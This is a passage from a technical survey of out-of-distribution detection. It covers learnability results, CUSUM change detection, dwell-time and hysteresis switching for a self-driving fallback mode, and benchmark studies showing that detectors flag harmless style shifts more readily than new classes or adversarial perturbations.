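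Most detectors work on a network's features, and the features of a bicycle and a pedestrian can overlap even though two different objects rarely produce identical photographs. Distance-preserving networks are designed to prevent this overlap.

Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. Fang and colleagues also consider all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports, meaning roughly that no input can come from both. Detection remains unlearnable across these pairs if the available rules can accept unlimited numbers of inputs and have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension, which is what makes learning possible in ordinary classification.

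Detection becomes learnable again under several conditions. For fully connected networks, including those with softmax or energy scores, Fang and colleagues prove that a large enough network can learn to detect OOD inputs under disjoint supports if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per channel, has more than 360,000 digits. A guarantee that relies on this number being finite gives little assurance for a training set of a million images.

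When there are only finitely many possible in-distributions, detection is learnable if and only if each one has a single rule that is nearly optimal both on its ordinary inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. For the car, one rule would have to accept ordinary traffic and reject bicycles, loose animals and camera faults, each about as well as a rule designed just for it. An operator can't verify this, because it concerns OOD inputs that nobody has collected.

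Another theorem assumes a limit on how tightly inputs can concentrate in any small region. Detection is then learnable if a perfect rule exists within a set of rules of limited complexity, because a small mistake in the boundary can affect only a small share of OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues also show that nearest-neighbour detection works in the limit of unlimited data if a minimum gap separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, the inputs lie in a bounded region and the known classes are themselves learnable. They leave open when OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data can be detected.

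### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

These theorems require a rate of learning that holds for all the distributions at once, which Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call uniform learnability. With it, an engineer can calculate in advance how many training inputs will bring the risk within a chosen margin of the best, with a chosen probability. They add a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, under which the algorithm eventually stops with the same guarantee but the number of inputs it needs depends on the unknown distribution.

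Disjoint supports are not enough to meet even the weaker standard. In Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Any finite sample of ordinary inputs leaves infinitely many candidates for the exception, and all the OOD inputs may equal that one number. These rules have a VC dimension of 1, so the example also disproves Fang and colleagues' conjecture that a finite VC dimension is sufficient whenever a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that, if a share $\alpha$ of inputs is OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all disjoint pairs. With 10% OOD inputs, this bound is 9%, one percentage point below the risk of accepting everything.

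Their positive results add further assumptions.

| Assumption, in addition to disjoint supports | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap $\tau$ between the supports | Yes | Only with a limit on the size of the familiar region |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a density that changes gradually, within known limits | Yes | Only with the same limit |
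| Convex familiar region, two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex familiar region, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The algorithm for the case with a gap resembles a nearest-neighbour detector. It accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training input and rejects the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, because no OOD input can be that close to an in-distribution one. All its errors are therefore false alarms, so an engineer can tell whether it has enough training data by testing it on fresh in-distribution inputs.

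The amount of training data needed can still be enormous. Suppose familiar inputs have ten features and fill a cube with sides of length $10\tau$. Covering the cube with balls of radius $\tau$ centred on training inputs takes at least 3.9 billion inputs. Real data usually occupy a much smaller part of the feature space, which may be why nearest-neighbour detectors work with far fewer.

If the region of familiar inputs is convex, a different algorithm can be used, which accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. This fails if nearly all the familiar inputs lie exactly on a circle and the rest inside it. The hull of any finite sample then touches the circle only at the sampled points, so the algorithm rejects nearly all future familiar inputs. Requiring the distribution of familiar inputs to have a density rules out this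 case, because no positive share of them can then lie on the region's boundary.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. That is plausible, but they don't test it. The gap $\tau$ is also hard to measure in a deployed system, because doing so would require the unfamiliar inputs that the detector is supposed to find.

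### CUSUM and the delay formula

A persistent shift gives a monitor more than one chance to notice it. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, combines evidence from successive scores. It needs the probability density of the scores before the shift, $f_0$, and after it, $f_1$. For each new score $x_n$, the monitor takes these steps:

1. Compute the log-likelihood ratio $\ell(x_n) = \log \frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}$, which is positive if the score is more probable after the shift.
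2. Add it to a running sum: $W_n = \max(0,\, W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n))$, starting from $W_0 = 0$. A negative sum becomes zero.
3. Raise an alarm if $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$.

The reset to zero prevents a long uneventful period from building up a large negative sum that a real shift would first have to cancel.

If the scores shift from N(0,1) to N(1,1), the log-likelihood ratio for each score is $x - 0.5$. Scores of 0.2, −0.7, 1.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 give running sums of 0, 0, 1.0, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.3, with negative totals reset to 0. No score exceeds 1.64, the 5% threshold for a single frame, but the sum shows that the last four are high as a group.

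The average increase per sample after the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D = \mathbb{E}_1[\ell(X)]$, which measures how different the new distribution is from the old one. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in their review *Quickest Change Detection*, show that a threshold of $b = \log \gamma$ keeps the mean time between false alarms at $\gamma$ samples or more. The sum must therefore climb to $\log\gamma$ at a rate of about $D$ per sample, which gives

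$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}.$$

For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. With a shift of one standard deviation, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 samples implies a delay of about 14 samples, and allowing one per million implies about 28. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the delay, whereas halving the shift quadruples it, to about 55 and 111 samples at those two rates. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's examples, the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, which is invisible in a plot of the data, and a related procedure takes around 500 samples to detect it.

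A threshold on single scores detects a shift much more slowly than CUSUM. For one false alarm per 1,000 samples, the threshold has to be 3.09, and a shift of one standard deviation then takes 55 samples on average to detect. For one false alarm per million, it takes about 11,500 samples, compared with 28 for CUSUM.

The formula is an approximation that ignores how far the sum overshoots the threshold, and it improves as false alarms become rarer. For the shift of one standard deviation, a finer calculation shows that $b = \log 1{,}000$ gives a false alarm about every 6,400 samples, with a delay of 14 samples. Lowering the threshold until false alarms come every 1,000 samples cuts the delay to between 10 and 11.

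No other procedure can improve on CUSUM by a standard that Lorden introduced in 1971, in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. He compared procedures with the same minimum time between false alarms by their longest average delay over all possible times of the change and all possible scores before it. CUSUM's average delay is longest when the change comes while its sum is at zero. Lorden proved that CUSUM becomes optimal as false alarms grow rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result for this worst-case problem. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal if its threshold is set so that the time between false alarms equals the required minimum, as *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) points out.

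### Where the assumptions fail

The exact result assumes independent scores, known densities and one permanent change. An operator can estimate $f_0$ from reference data but seldom knows $f_1$. A common substitute, the generalised likelihood ratio, uses the size of shift that best fits the recent scores. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that for many families of distributions it has the same delay in the limit as a procedure that knows $f_1$. It needs more computation, because it has to re-examine past scores, or at least those in a recent window, at every step.

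Errors in $f_0$ cause more trouble. Suppose ordinary scores in service follow N(0.25,1) rather than N(0,1), perhaps because the new cameras are slightly darker, but the model still works as well as before. With the same threshold of $\log 1{,}000$, the mean time between alarms falls from about 6,400 samples to about 410. Because the procedure accumulates small differences efficiently, it is also sensitive to harmless ones.

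Successive scores are rarely independent either. Lai extended the theory to dependent data by replacing $D$ with the average information that each new score adds to the previous ones. The procedure then requires the density of each score given all earlier scores, which is hard to estimate for video.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared the formula with a monitor on real text generated by language models. The change to be detected was the first token, or word fragment, that human annotators had marked as hallucinated. Itkin measured 33 features per token and estimated the divergence between faithful and hallucinated tokens at 3.5. For one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula then gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens.

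The best monitor, a recurrent network whose outputs fed a CUSUM, caught only 24% of the responses with hallucinations, with an average delay of 11.5 tokens when it did. Counting each miss as a delay until the end of the response raises the average delay for all detectors of this type to between 56 and 66 tokens. The setting wasn't especially strict, since it allowed roughly one false alarm per response of average length (about 120 tokens).

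Itkin traces most of the gap to the score. Compressing 33 features into one number left an effective 0.78 of the 3.5 units of divergence, which implies a delay of 5.9 tokens. The rest comes from a regime that neither version of the theory describes well. Neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the usual correction for dependence predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, which is far too long. Improving the score also shortened the delay more than accumulating scores with CUSUM did. Replacing a linear classifier with a nonlinear one reduced the delay from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the nonlinear one saved another 4.5.

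The assumption of a permanent change fails here as well. Hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens, so a typical alarm would come around the time the passage ended. Itkin doesn't cover how to re-arm the monitor afterwards. One approach, from *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012), is to treat a return to normal as another change to detect. Exchanging $f_0$ and $f_1$ gives a matching optimality result for clearing an alarm.

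### How a sensitive detector makes behaviour erratic

Suppose the idealised detector from the earlier example, which flags 5% of ordinary frames and 64% of OOD frames, processes ten independent frames per second. On an ordinary road, a false alarm starts about every two seconds and usually lasts one frame. A car that brakes at each alarm will jerk almost continuously, even though the detector is flagging ordinary frames at exactly the 5% rate it was calibrated for.

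A confirmation rule raises the alarm only after $k$ flagged frames in a row. If each frame has a probability $p$ of being flagged, the mean number of frames until this happens is

$$\frac{1-p^k}{p^k(1-p)}.$$

The formula gives the false-alarm interval with $p = 0.05$ and the wait for a true alarm with $p = 0.64$.

| Flagged frames required in a row | Mean time between false alarms | Mean wait for a true alarm |
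|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 1.6 frames |
| 2 | 42 seconds | 4.0 frames |
| 3 | 14 minutes | 7.8 frames |
| 4 | 4.7 hours | 13.8 frames |

Requiring three frames makes false alarms about 400 times rarer but adds roughly 0.6 seconds to the detection delay. A car at 30 metres per second travels 19 metres in that time. The rule also misses more brief events. If a bicycle is visible for only five frames, the chance of an alarm falls from 99% to 45%.

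Raising the threshold on single frames until false alarms are equally rare would make the mean wait longer, at about 21 frames. CUSUM would need about 4.5 frames by the approximate formula, if its two densities were correct. The confirmation rule is a reasonable compromise because it doesn't require a model of the OOD scores.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent from frame to frame, which doesn't hold for consecutive video frames. If an odd shadow causes one frame to be flagged, it will probably cause the next to be flagged too. Suppose 5% of ordinary frames are still flagged, but a flagged frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A run of flagged frames then starts every ten seconds on average, and 64% of these runs last at least three frames. The three-frame rule therefore produces a false alarm about every 16 seconds instead of every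 14 minutes. Missed detections also persist, so an OOD object that the detector misses in one frame may go undetected for many more. Engineers need to measure the length of these runs on recorded drives because it can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone.

### Hysteresis and minimum dwell time

Chattering is a familiar problem in control engineering. Course slides from TU Delft describe it as the main problem when a supervisor switches between controllers, and give hysteresis and dwell time as remedies. With hysteresis, the supervisor changes controller only when another performs better by a fixed margin. With a dwell time, it keeps each controller for at least a set period.

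Hysteresis suits a score that changes slowly, but it does little against independent noise. With the earlier thresholds of 1.64 to start an alarm and 1.2 to clear it, and with independent scores, each ordinary score has an 88% chance of being below 1.2. A false alarm therefore still clears after 1.1 frames on average, and another begins about two seconds later. A much lower clearing threshold would keep the alarm on for longer, but it could also leave the car in fallback on an ordinary street where scores are slightly high. Confirmation removes isolated spikes, but it can't remove a slow oscillation that stays above the threshold for several frames at a time.

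A minimum dwell time limits how often the system can switch, regardless of the scores, but it makes each false alarm last longer. If the car must stay in fallback for five seconds after any alarm, the single-frame detector causes about nine alarms a minute rather than 28, but the share of time in fallback rises from 5% to 71%. Adding the three-frame rule reduces that share to 0.6%, again assuming independent frames.

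Applying a dwell time to normal operation is riskier because it blocks a true alarm until the period ends. *Robust output stabilization*, a 2009 control paper, shows that a system's output can drift far from its target before a dwell-time supervisor is allowed to switch. Its alternative supervisor uses hysteresis without a dwell time and switches as soon as the output crosses a boundary. For a safety monitor, this favours requiring a dwell time before leaving fallback but not before entering it.

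### When switching is stable

Even if both modes are safe on their own, switching between them can make a system unstable. Each switch may jolt the car, and if the next one comes before the jolt has died away, the disturbances can build up. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that switching among stable linear systems is stable if it is slow enough on average. Tanwani (2022), in the slides *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, gives the definition. The number of switches between times $s$ and $t$ must satisfy

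$$N(t,s) \le N_0 + \frac{t-s}{\tau_a},$$

where $\tau_a$ is the average dwell time and $N_0$ allows for short bursts. Setting $N_0 = 1$ gives a strict minimum dwell time.

A standard argument shows how long $\tau_a$ has to be. Let $V$ measure the size of the disturbance, much as energy does. Suppose $V$ decays at a rate $\lambda$ in either mode and a switch can multiply it by at most $\mu$. After $t$ seconds and $N$ switches,

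$$V(t) \le \mu^N e^{-\lambda t}\, V(0),$$

which shrinks in the long run if $\tau_a > (\log\mu)/\lambda$. For example, if a switch can quadruple $V$ and $\lambda$ is 0.5 per second, the average time between switches has to exceed 2.8 seconds. The single-frame detector starts a false alarm about every two seconds, and each alarm involves a switch to fallback and another back. The average is therefore only about one second, and the theorem gives no guarantee. The car might still be stable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

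Confirmation and hysteresis reduce the average rate of switching, but random false alarms can still arrive in bursts larger than any fixed $N_0$. A timer sets a firm limit. If it makes each visit to fallback last at least six seconds, the average time between switches can't fall below three seconds, apart from an initial burst of two. Hespanha and Morse showed that a suitable form of hysteresis can also produce slow average switching in adaptive control. *Stabilization of jump-diffusion stochastic differential equations by hysteresis switching* (2025) applied hysteresis switching to systems with random noise and sudden jumps, with constants that control the dwell time and the number of switches.

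An engineer can't always replace a strict minimum time between switches (dwell time) with an average of the same length, because the average may not guarantee stability even when the strict minimum does. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

The basic theorem also assumes that every mode is stable by itself. This is doubtful for normal operation during a harmful shift, because the controller may be steering in response to objects that the classifier has misclassified. *A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) allows some unstable modes if stable ones compensate for them, even when the system spends more time in the unstable ones. Applying this result requires a model of how quickly the car's behaviour deteriorates while its perception is wrong.

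Vu and Morgansen, in *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays*, study linear systems in which the signal to switch arrives late. Their stability guarantee requires an upper limit on this delay as well as a lower limit on the average dwell time. Confirmation rules help meet the dwell-time condition but lengthen the delay. CUSUM's formula gives only the average delay, and individual delays can be much longer. If the detector's score doesn't respond to a shift, the delay has no upper limit.

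## Image experiments on harmless changes and small perturbations

The formulas for delay and switching take the detector's score as given, so experiments are needed to find out which changes affect it. Most of these experiments use image classifiers, since researchers can easily blur a photograph, replace it with a sketch or swap in an object from a new class. The results suggest that many detectors designed to find new classes respond more strongly to changes of style or framing, which don't alter the correct label, than to new classes.

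### New classes without a new style

When unfamiliar images differ from the training images in several ways at once, it is hard to tell which difference a detector responds to. Researchers who use ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the familiar data often take OOD images from collections of wildlife, scenery or textures. A detector can do well on close-ups of textures without being sensitive to classes absent from its training data. Some test sets also include familiar classes by mistake. One lists "pastry dough" as new although ImageNet already has a class for dough, and another lists "basin", whose photographs often look the same as those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class.

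Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to avoid these problems. They drew candidate classes from the larger collection that the 1,000 standard classes came from, so all the photographs were collected the same way. They removed every class above or below a familiar one in the label hierarchy. They also removed all organisms, because the hierarchy mixes biological groups with everyday ones such as "herbivore". Then they spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six more reviewing the images, which left 31,807 images from 637 classes. The resulting set is cleaner, but researchers can't use it to test how a detector handles unfamiliar animals.

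Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score had an average AUROC of 79.8%, and the best of the others reached 80.7%. The gains over softmax were larger on OpenImage-O, an earlier test set from a different source. ViM, which combines features with logits, beat softmax by 4.3 points on that set, and ASH-B, which reshapes the activations, beat it by 5.5. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM equalled softmax and ASH-B fell 0.3 points behind. Among the images on which these detectors differed most from softmax, ViM tended to flag texture-like pictures and ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text.

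Even the small remaining gains are not clearly useful. Yang and colleagues split the familiar images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The softmax score rated a correctly classified image as more normal than a new-class image 86.9% of the time, and a misclassified image as more normal than a new-class image 54.7% of the time. With the largest logit as the score, the figures were 86.3% and 61.8%. If the classifier is right on 76% of familiar images, the overall AUROC would rise from 79.2% to 80.4%, entirely because misclassified images now look more normal. That makes a monitor worse at catching wrong predictions, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions on familiar images fell from 86.4% to 77.7%.

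### Sketches, renditions and a zoomed ostrich

Yang and colleagues also replaced the ordinary photographs of familiar classes with sketches, corrupted photographs, and renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys. A monitor meant to detect new classes should accept all of these. The AUROCs in the table measure how well each detector separates new-class photographs from familiar-class images, averaged over the 13 networks. The last three columns give the share of *correctly classified* images that each detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of new-class photographs.

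| Detector | AUROC against ordinary photographs | AUROC against sketches | Ordinary photographs discarded | Renditions discarded | Corrupted photographs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8% | 46.4% | 18.0% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 39.9% | 19.3% | 61.2% | 67.4% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 31.8% | 22.2% | 68.8% | 85.3% |
| ReAct | 63.4% | 36.9% | 27.1% | 68.0% | 73.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 30.7% | 59.0% | 80.2% | 91.7% |
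| Nearest neighbours | 59.3% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 83.1% | 92.3% |

All nine detectors scored below 50% against sketches. The nearest-neighbour detector gave a sketch of a familiar object a higher abnormality score than a photograph of an unfamiliar one almost three times out of four.

Yang and colleagues conclude that modern detectors are more susceptible to covariate shift than softmax. The AUROCs support this well for energy and ViM, which match softmax on ordinary photographs but fall much further under covariate shift. They support it less well for nearest neighbours, which trail softmax by about 20 points on both ordinary photographs and sketches. Most of that deficit seems to come from weak detection of new classes.

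Rejecting some of the sketches is justified, because the classifier mislabels them. The last three columns cover rejected images that the classifier labelled correctly. At a threshold that still misses a quarter of new-class photographs, softmax rejects 42% of the correctly labelled renditions, and ViM rejects 69%.

Zooming in on a photograph can be enough to make some detectors raise a false alarm. Yang and colleagues give the example of an ostrich that the classifier identified with almost 100% confidence. Softmax, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked the original photograph as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the zoom, the classifier still identified the ostrich with 98% confidence, and softmax ranked the picture above 95.3% of the OOD images. That figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. At the threshold used in the table, which rejects 75%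 of the OOD images, ViM and ReAct would wrongly flag the zoomed-in picture, while energy and softmax would accept it.

Detectors might respond more strongly to renditions than to new-class photographs simply because renditions are further from the training data. Yang and colleagues tested this by measuring each image's distance to its closest ImageNet photograph, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They divided each group of images into 100 subsets by distance and fitted a line of AUROC against distance for each group. For energy, the line for renditions started about 9.5 points higher than the line for new classes. ViM and ReAct also responded significantly more to renditions, while softmax showed no clear difference. The comparison depends on distances from the separate network, which may not match what the classifier treats as similar.

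They also tested the detectors on untrained networks. A network with random weights has no familiar data, so every AUROC should be near 50%. On five random versions of ResNet-50, seven detectors stayed near 50% for ImageNet-OOD but consistently scored blurred photographs as abnormal, and noisy photographs and renditions as normal. The same happened on two other architectures, except with ViM on one of them. Part of a detector's response to blur may therefore come from the network's structure rather than its training. The experiment doesn't measure how large that part is after training, when the features are very different.

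### Shifted images in the normal set

Standard benchmarks rarely penalise these false alarms because their normal images come from the same source as the training data. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues added a second test, full-spectrum detection, which also counts shifted images of familiar classes as normal. For ImageNet, the shifted images are photographs corrupted in one of 15 ways at one of five levels of severity, the renditions described above, and newer photographs that other researchers collected to replicate ImageNet's test set. The OOD images stay the same, so any fall in AUROC comes from the added normal images.

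On the harder OOD images, most detectors scored more than ten points lower on the full-spectrum test than on the standard one. Softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which trains the classifier to sort images into broad groups as well as individual classes, fell the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%. It scored below softmax on the standard test but above it on the full-spectrum test, so the ranking depends on whether shifted images count as normal.

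The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% on the standard test images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum ones, so it was wrong on nearly half of the images that count as normal in the second test. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurred dog something unknown, and that flagging it prevents the classifier from generalising. That is a good argument when the classifier recognises the dog, but if it answers "car", flagging the image is useful even though it lowers full-spectrum AUROC.

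Medical images allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can remove the artefact that makes an image unfamiliar and keep the rest. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024), Anthony and Kamnitsas trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without annotations, then tested them on images with these artefacts and on copies with the artefacts removed. An artefact sometimes made the classifier more confident, whereas softmax detectors rely on unfamiliar images making it less confident. Detectors that use features were generally better at finding the artefacts but worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. If a ruler doesn't affect the diagnosis, detecting it reliably only adds false alarms.

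### Which alarms count as false

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose judging every monitor by the wrong predictions it stops. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, where the scope is the set of inputs on which the model is correct. One of their reasons is that nobody can say exactly where "out of distribution" begins. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, and no factor stood out as the point where the images became OOD.

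Suppose a monitor rejects 1,000 images at each brightness. The number of false alarms varies with the target as follows.

| Brightness factor | Target: new classes | Target: any change | Target: wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 937 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 804 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 552 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0 | 379 |

The same alarms at factor 2 count as all mistakes, all correct or mostly mistakes, depending on the column. Only the last column changes with the harm done by the shift.

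Guérin and colleagues also asked how safe a model would be with a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD image and nothing else. They could simulate this because they knew which set each image came from. They tested two networks on each of 27 OOD sets, covering new classes, covariate shifts and deliberate perturbations. Even with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors, because the model also made errors on in-distribution images. The detector caught a smaller share for covariate shifts and perturbations, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

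The 93% figure is probably too high for a deployed system, because it depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 6.3% of 10,000 ordinary images, or 630 images. If the test adds 10,000 images from new classes, all of them errors, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. Where new classes are rare, most errors happen on familiar-looking inputs, and OOD detectors are not meant to find those errors.

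Several other groups have adopted the same target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, wherever the inputs come from. Dario and colleagues, whose runway monitors rejected many correct detections, describe OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

Which detector performs better also depends on which images count as normal. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared softmax with GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients. When all of ImageNet's validation images counted as normal, as in the conventional test, softmax's FPR95 was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's. When only the correctly classified images counted as normal, softmax's was 16.6 points better. GradNorm's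 score on the conventional test had benefited from accepting images that the classifier got wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine detectors on 45 classifiers and eight sets of images, counting both accepted errors and rejected correct predictions as mistakes. They set each threshold so that it accepted either 95% or 99% of the correctly classified training images. No detector consistently beat softmax by a significant margin. On one older network, for example, softmax made mistakes on 31.8% of images at the 99% setting, compared with 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for ViM. At the 95% setting, ReAct was ahead by less than a percentage point. Some detectors almost failed on one network and were the best on another.

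Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion about softmax. It beat the other eight detectors on all five pairs of test sets, including those with sketches and corrupted photographs, when detectors were scored by how well they caught wrong predictions. ReAct did better in Guérin and colleagues' own experiments, which used smaller images, and its benefit was clearest under the same kind of scoring. But all three groups found that the conventional test is a poor measure of how well a detector catches errors.

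Two groups of researchers have good reasons to keep other detection targets. Yang and colleagues want new-class detection for systems that collect examples of unfamiliar objects and learn from them. Such a system needs to recognise a bicycle as new, which is a different problem from detecting a misclassified pedestrian. Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, want detectors to find many kinds of shift, including some that leave the label unchanged. They argue that raising a warning can be easier than making a model robust. An operator may also want to identify computer-generated images whether or not the classifier labels them correctly. When a picture contains both a knife and a hat, a classifier limited to one label may return "hat" and leave the dangerous object unreported.

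One weakness of scoring by errors is that it needs labelled examples of the conditions in question. A monitor tested only on daytime errors may be useless in fog. In Dario and colleagues' landing experiment, the error monitor missed nearly all the errors under severe noise, while the OOD monitor rejected everything. This result doesn't refute Guérin and colleagues, because they propose a way to score monitors, not to build them, and the OOD monitor did better in that test when scored by the errors it stopped. The result does support their suggestion that tests of error detection should include OOD images, which they say is rarely done.

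They also conclude that engineers should leave out the training images a classifier gets wrong when fitting its monitor. Even a well-trained classifier gets some wrong (127 of 50,000 in their case), and engineers usually include these as examples of normal data. Leaving them out raised the share of errors that one simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

### Small deliberate perturbations

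A perturbation chosen to fool a classifier can change its answer while the picture looks almost the same to a person. Guille-Escuret and colleagues included such perturbations in their benchmark, BROAD, alongside new classes, computer-generated images, severe corruptions and pictures containing several familiar classes. In the worst case, a vision transformer's accuracy fell from 85.3% on clean images to 0.4% on perturbed ones. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 28.2%. Perturbations computed for one of these networks lowered the other's accuracy less, reducing the ResNet-50's to between 43% and 68%.

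The detectors hardly noticed. The table shows AUROC for separating shifted images from clean ones, averaged over several sets of each kind.

| Detector and network | New classes | Perturbations | Severe corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, transformer | 90.6% | 58.5% | 78.6% |
| Energy, transformer | 95.5% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| ViM, transformer | 95.8% | 56.9% | 79.8% |
| Softmax, ResNet-50 | 67.3% | 61.2% | 86.7% |
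| Energy, ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 59.6% | 91.1% |
| ViM, ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 62.9% | 87.0% |

Noise, blur, snow and glare raised these detectors' scores far more reliably than small perturbations that can make nearly every prediction wrong. A system that relied on these detectors would often stop because of snow but keep running during an attack. The perturbation figures include attempts that failed to change the classifier's answer, which are less harmful to miss.

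Mahalanobis distance averaged over all the layers did much better on the transformer, with an AUROC of 85.6% for perturbations and 95.6% for corruptions. But its AUROC was only 26.1% for pictures containing several familiar classes, which it usually scored as *more* normal than ordinary pictures. Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined several scores by modelling how they vary together on familiar images. Their best combination averaged 84.4% over the five kinds of shift on the transformer, compared with 77.6% for the best single detector. On the ResNet-50, the gain was only about two points. The combined detector is also very sensitive to corruptions (92.8%), and an operator looking for new classes would regard many of these detections as false alarms.

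These perturbations targeted the classifier, but an adversary who knows about the detector can also target its score, either to hide an unfamiliar input or to raise an alarm on an ordinary one. The figures above are therefore probably optimistic for a system under attack. Zhang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Inkawhich and others showing that detectors give attackers another target and that attacks can easily compromise existing methods.

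### Transformers and large pretrained models

Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their results may not carry over to newer vision models. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with two transformers whose accuracy on ImageNet was about five points higher. The transformers were not clearly better at detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, performed much worse on both transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis score improved. Researchers designed most of these detectors for convolutional networks, which may explain the difference.

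BROAD appears to contradict this, since its transformer was much better at detecting new classes than its ResNet-50. The choice of test images may explain part of this gap. One of BROAD's three new-class sets is ImageNet-O, whose creators selected images that had fooled a ResNet-50, which puts that network at a disadvantage.

The results for models pretrained on very large collections are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP, which matches images with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture. With a simple classification layer trained on top, DINOv2 did better than the ordinary classifier in every detection test, including the full-spectrum ones, and was more accurate. CLIP did better on the easier OOD images in both the standard and full-spectrum tests, but its results on the harder ones were mixed. Many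 of the "new" classes were probably in the pretraining data and missing only from the final layer's training, so the tests may overestimate how well these models would handle an object missing from both.

### Unstable measurements

Differences of a few points between detectors mean little if each detector's score varies by more than that between training runs. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (2023), trained the same ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed. Its accuracy hardly varied, averaging 92.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They ran seven detectors on each version, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC differed by 50 points between the best and worst seeds, and its rank ranged from first to last, while softmax's AUROC varied by only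 3.3 points.

Szyc and colleagues' explanation is that training with different seeds produces classifiers that separate the ten classes about equally well but arrange the features differently. A distance-based detector has to model the whole arrangement, in about 2,000 dimensions, from only 5,000 images per class. Detectors that use the logits depend more on the boundaries between classes, which vary less from seed to seed.

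However, the softmax detector's AUROC can vary widely between seeds. It varied by 15 points on a smaller network trained on 100 classes. On a text classifier that sorted news articles, it varied by 36 points, more than any of the other six detectors, although the classifier's accuracy stayed between roughly 97% and 98%.

Other details of training had similar effects. The same detector's AUROC ranged from 70% to 89% across three public implementations of ResNet with accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%. Training on blended pairs of images reduced the energy score's AUROC to 29% on images of house numbers, while the softmax score's AUROC stayed at 89%. This fits Krumpl and colleagues' later finding that such training methods can harm detectors. In contrast, choosing a different random sample of OOD images changed AUROC by only about one point.

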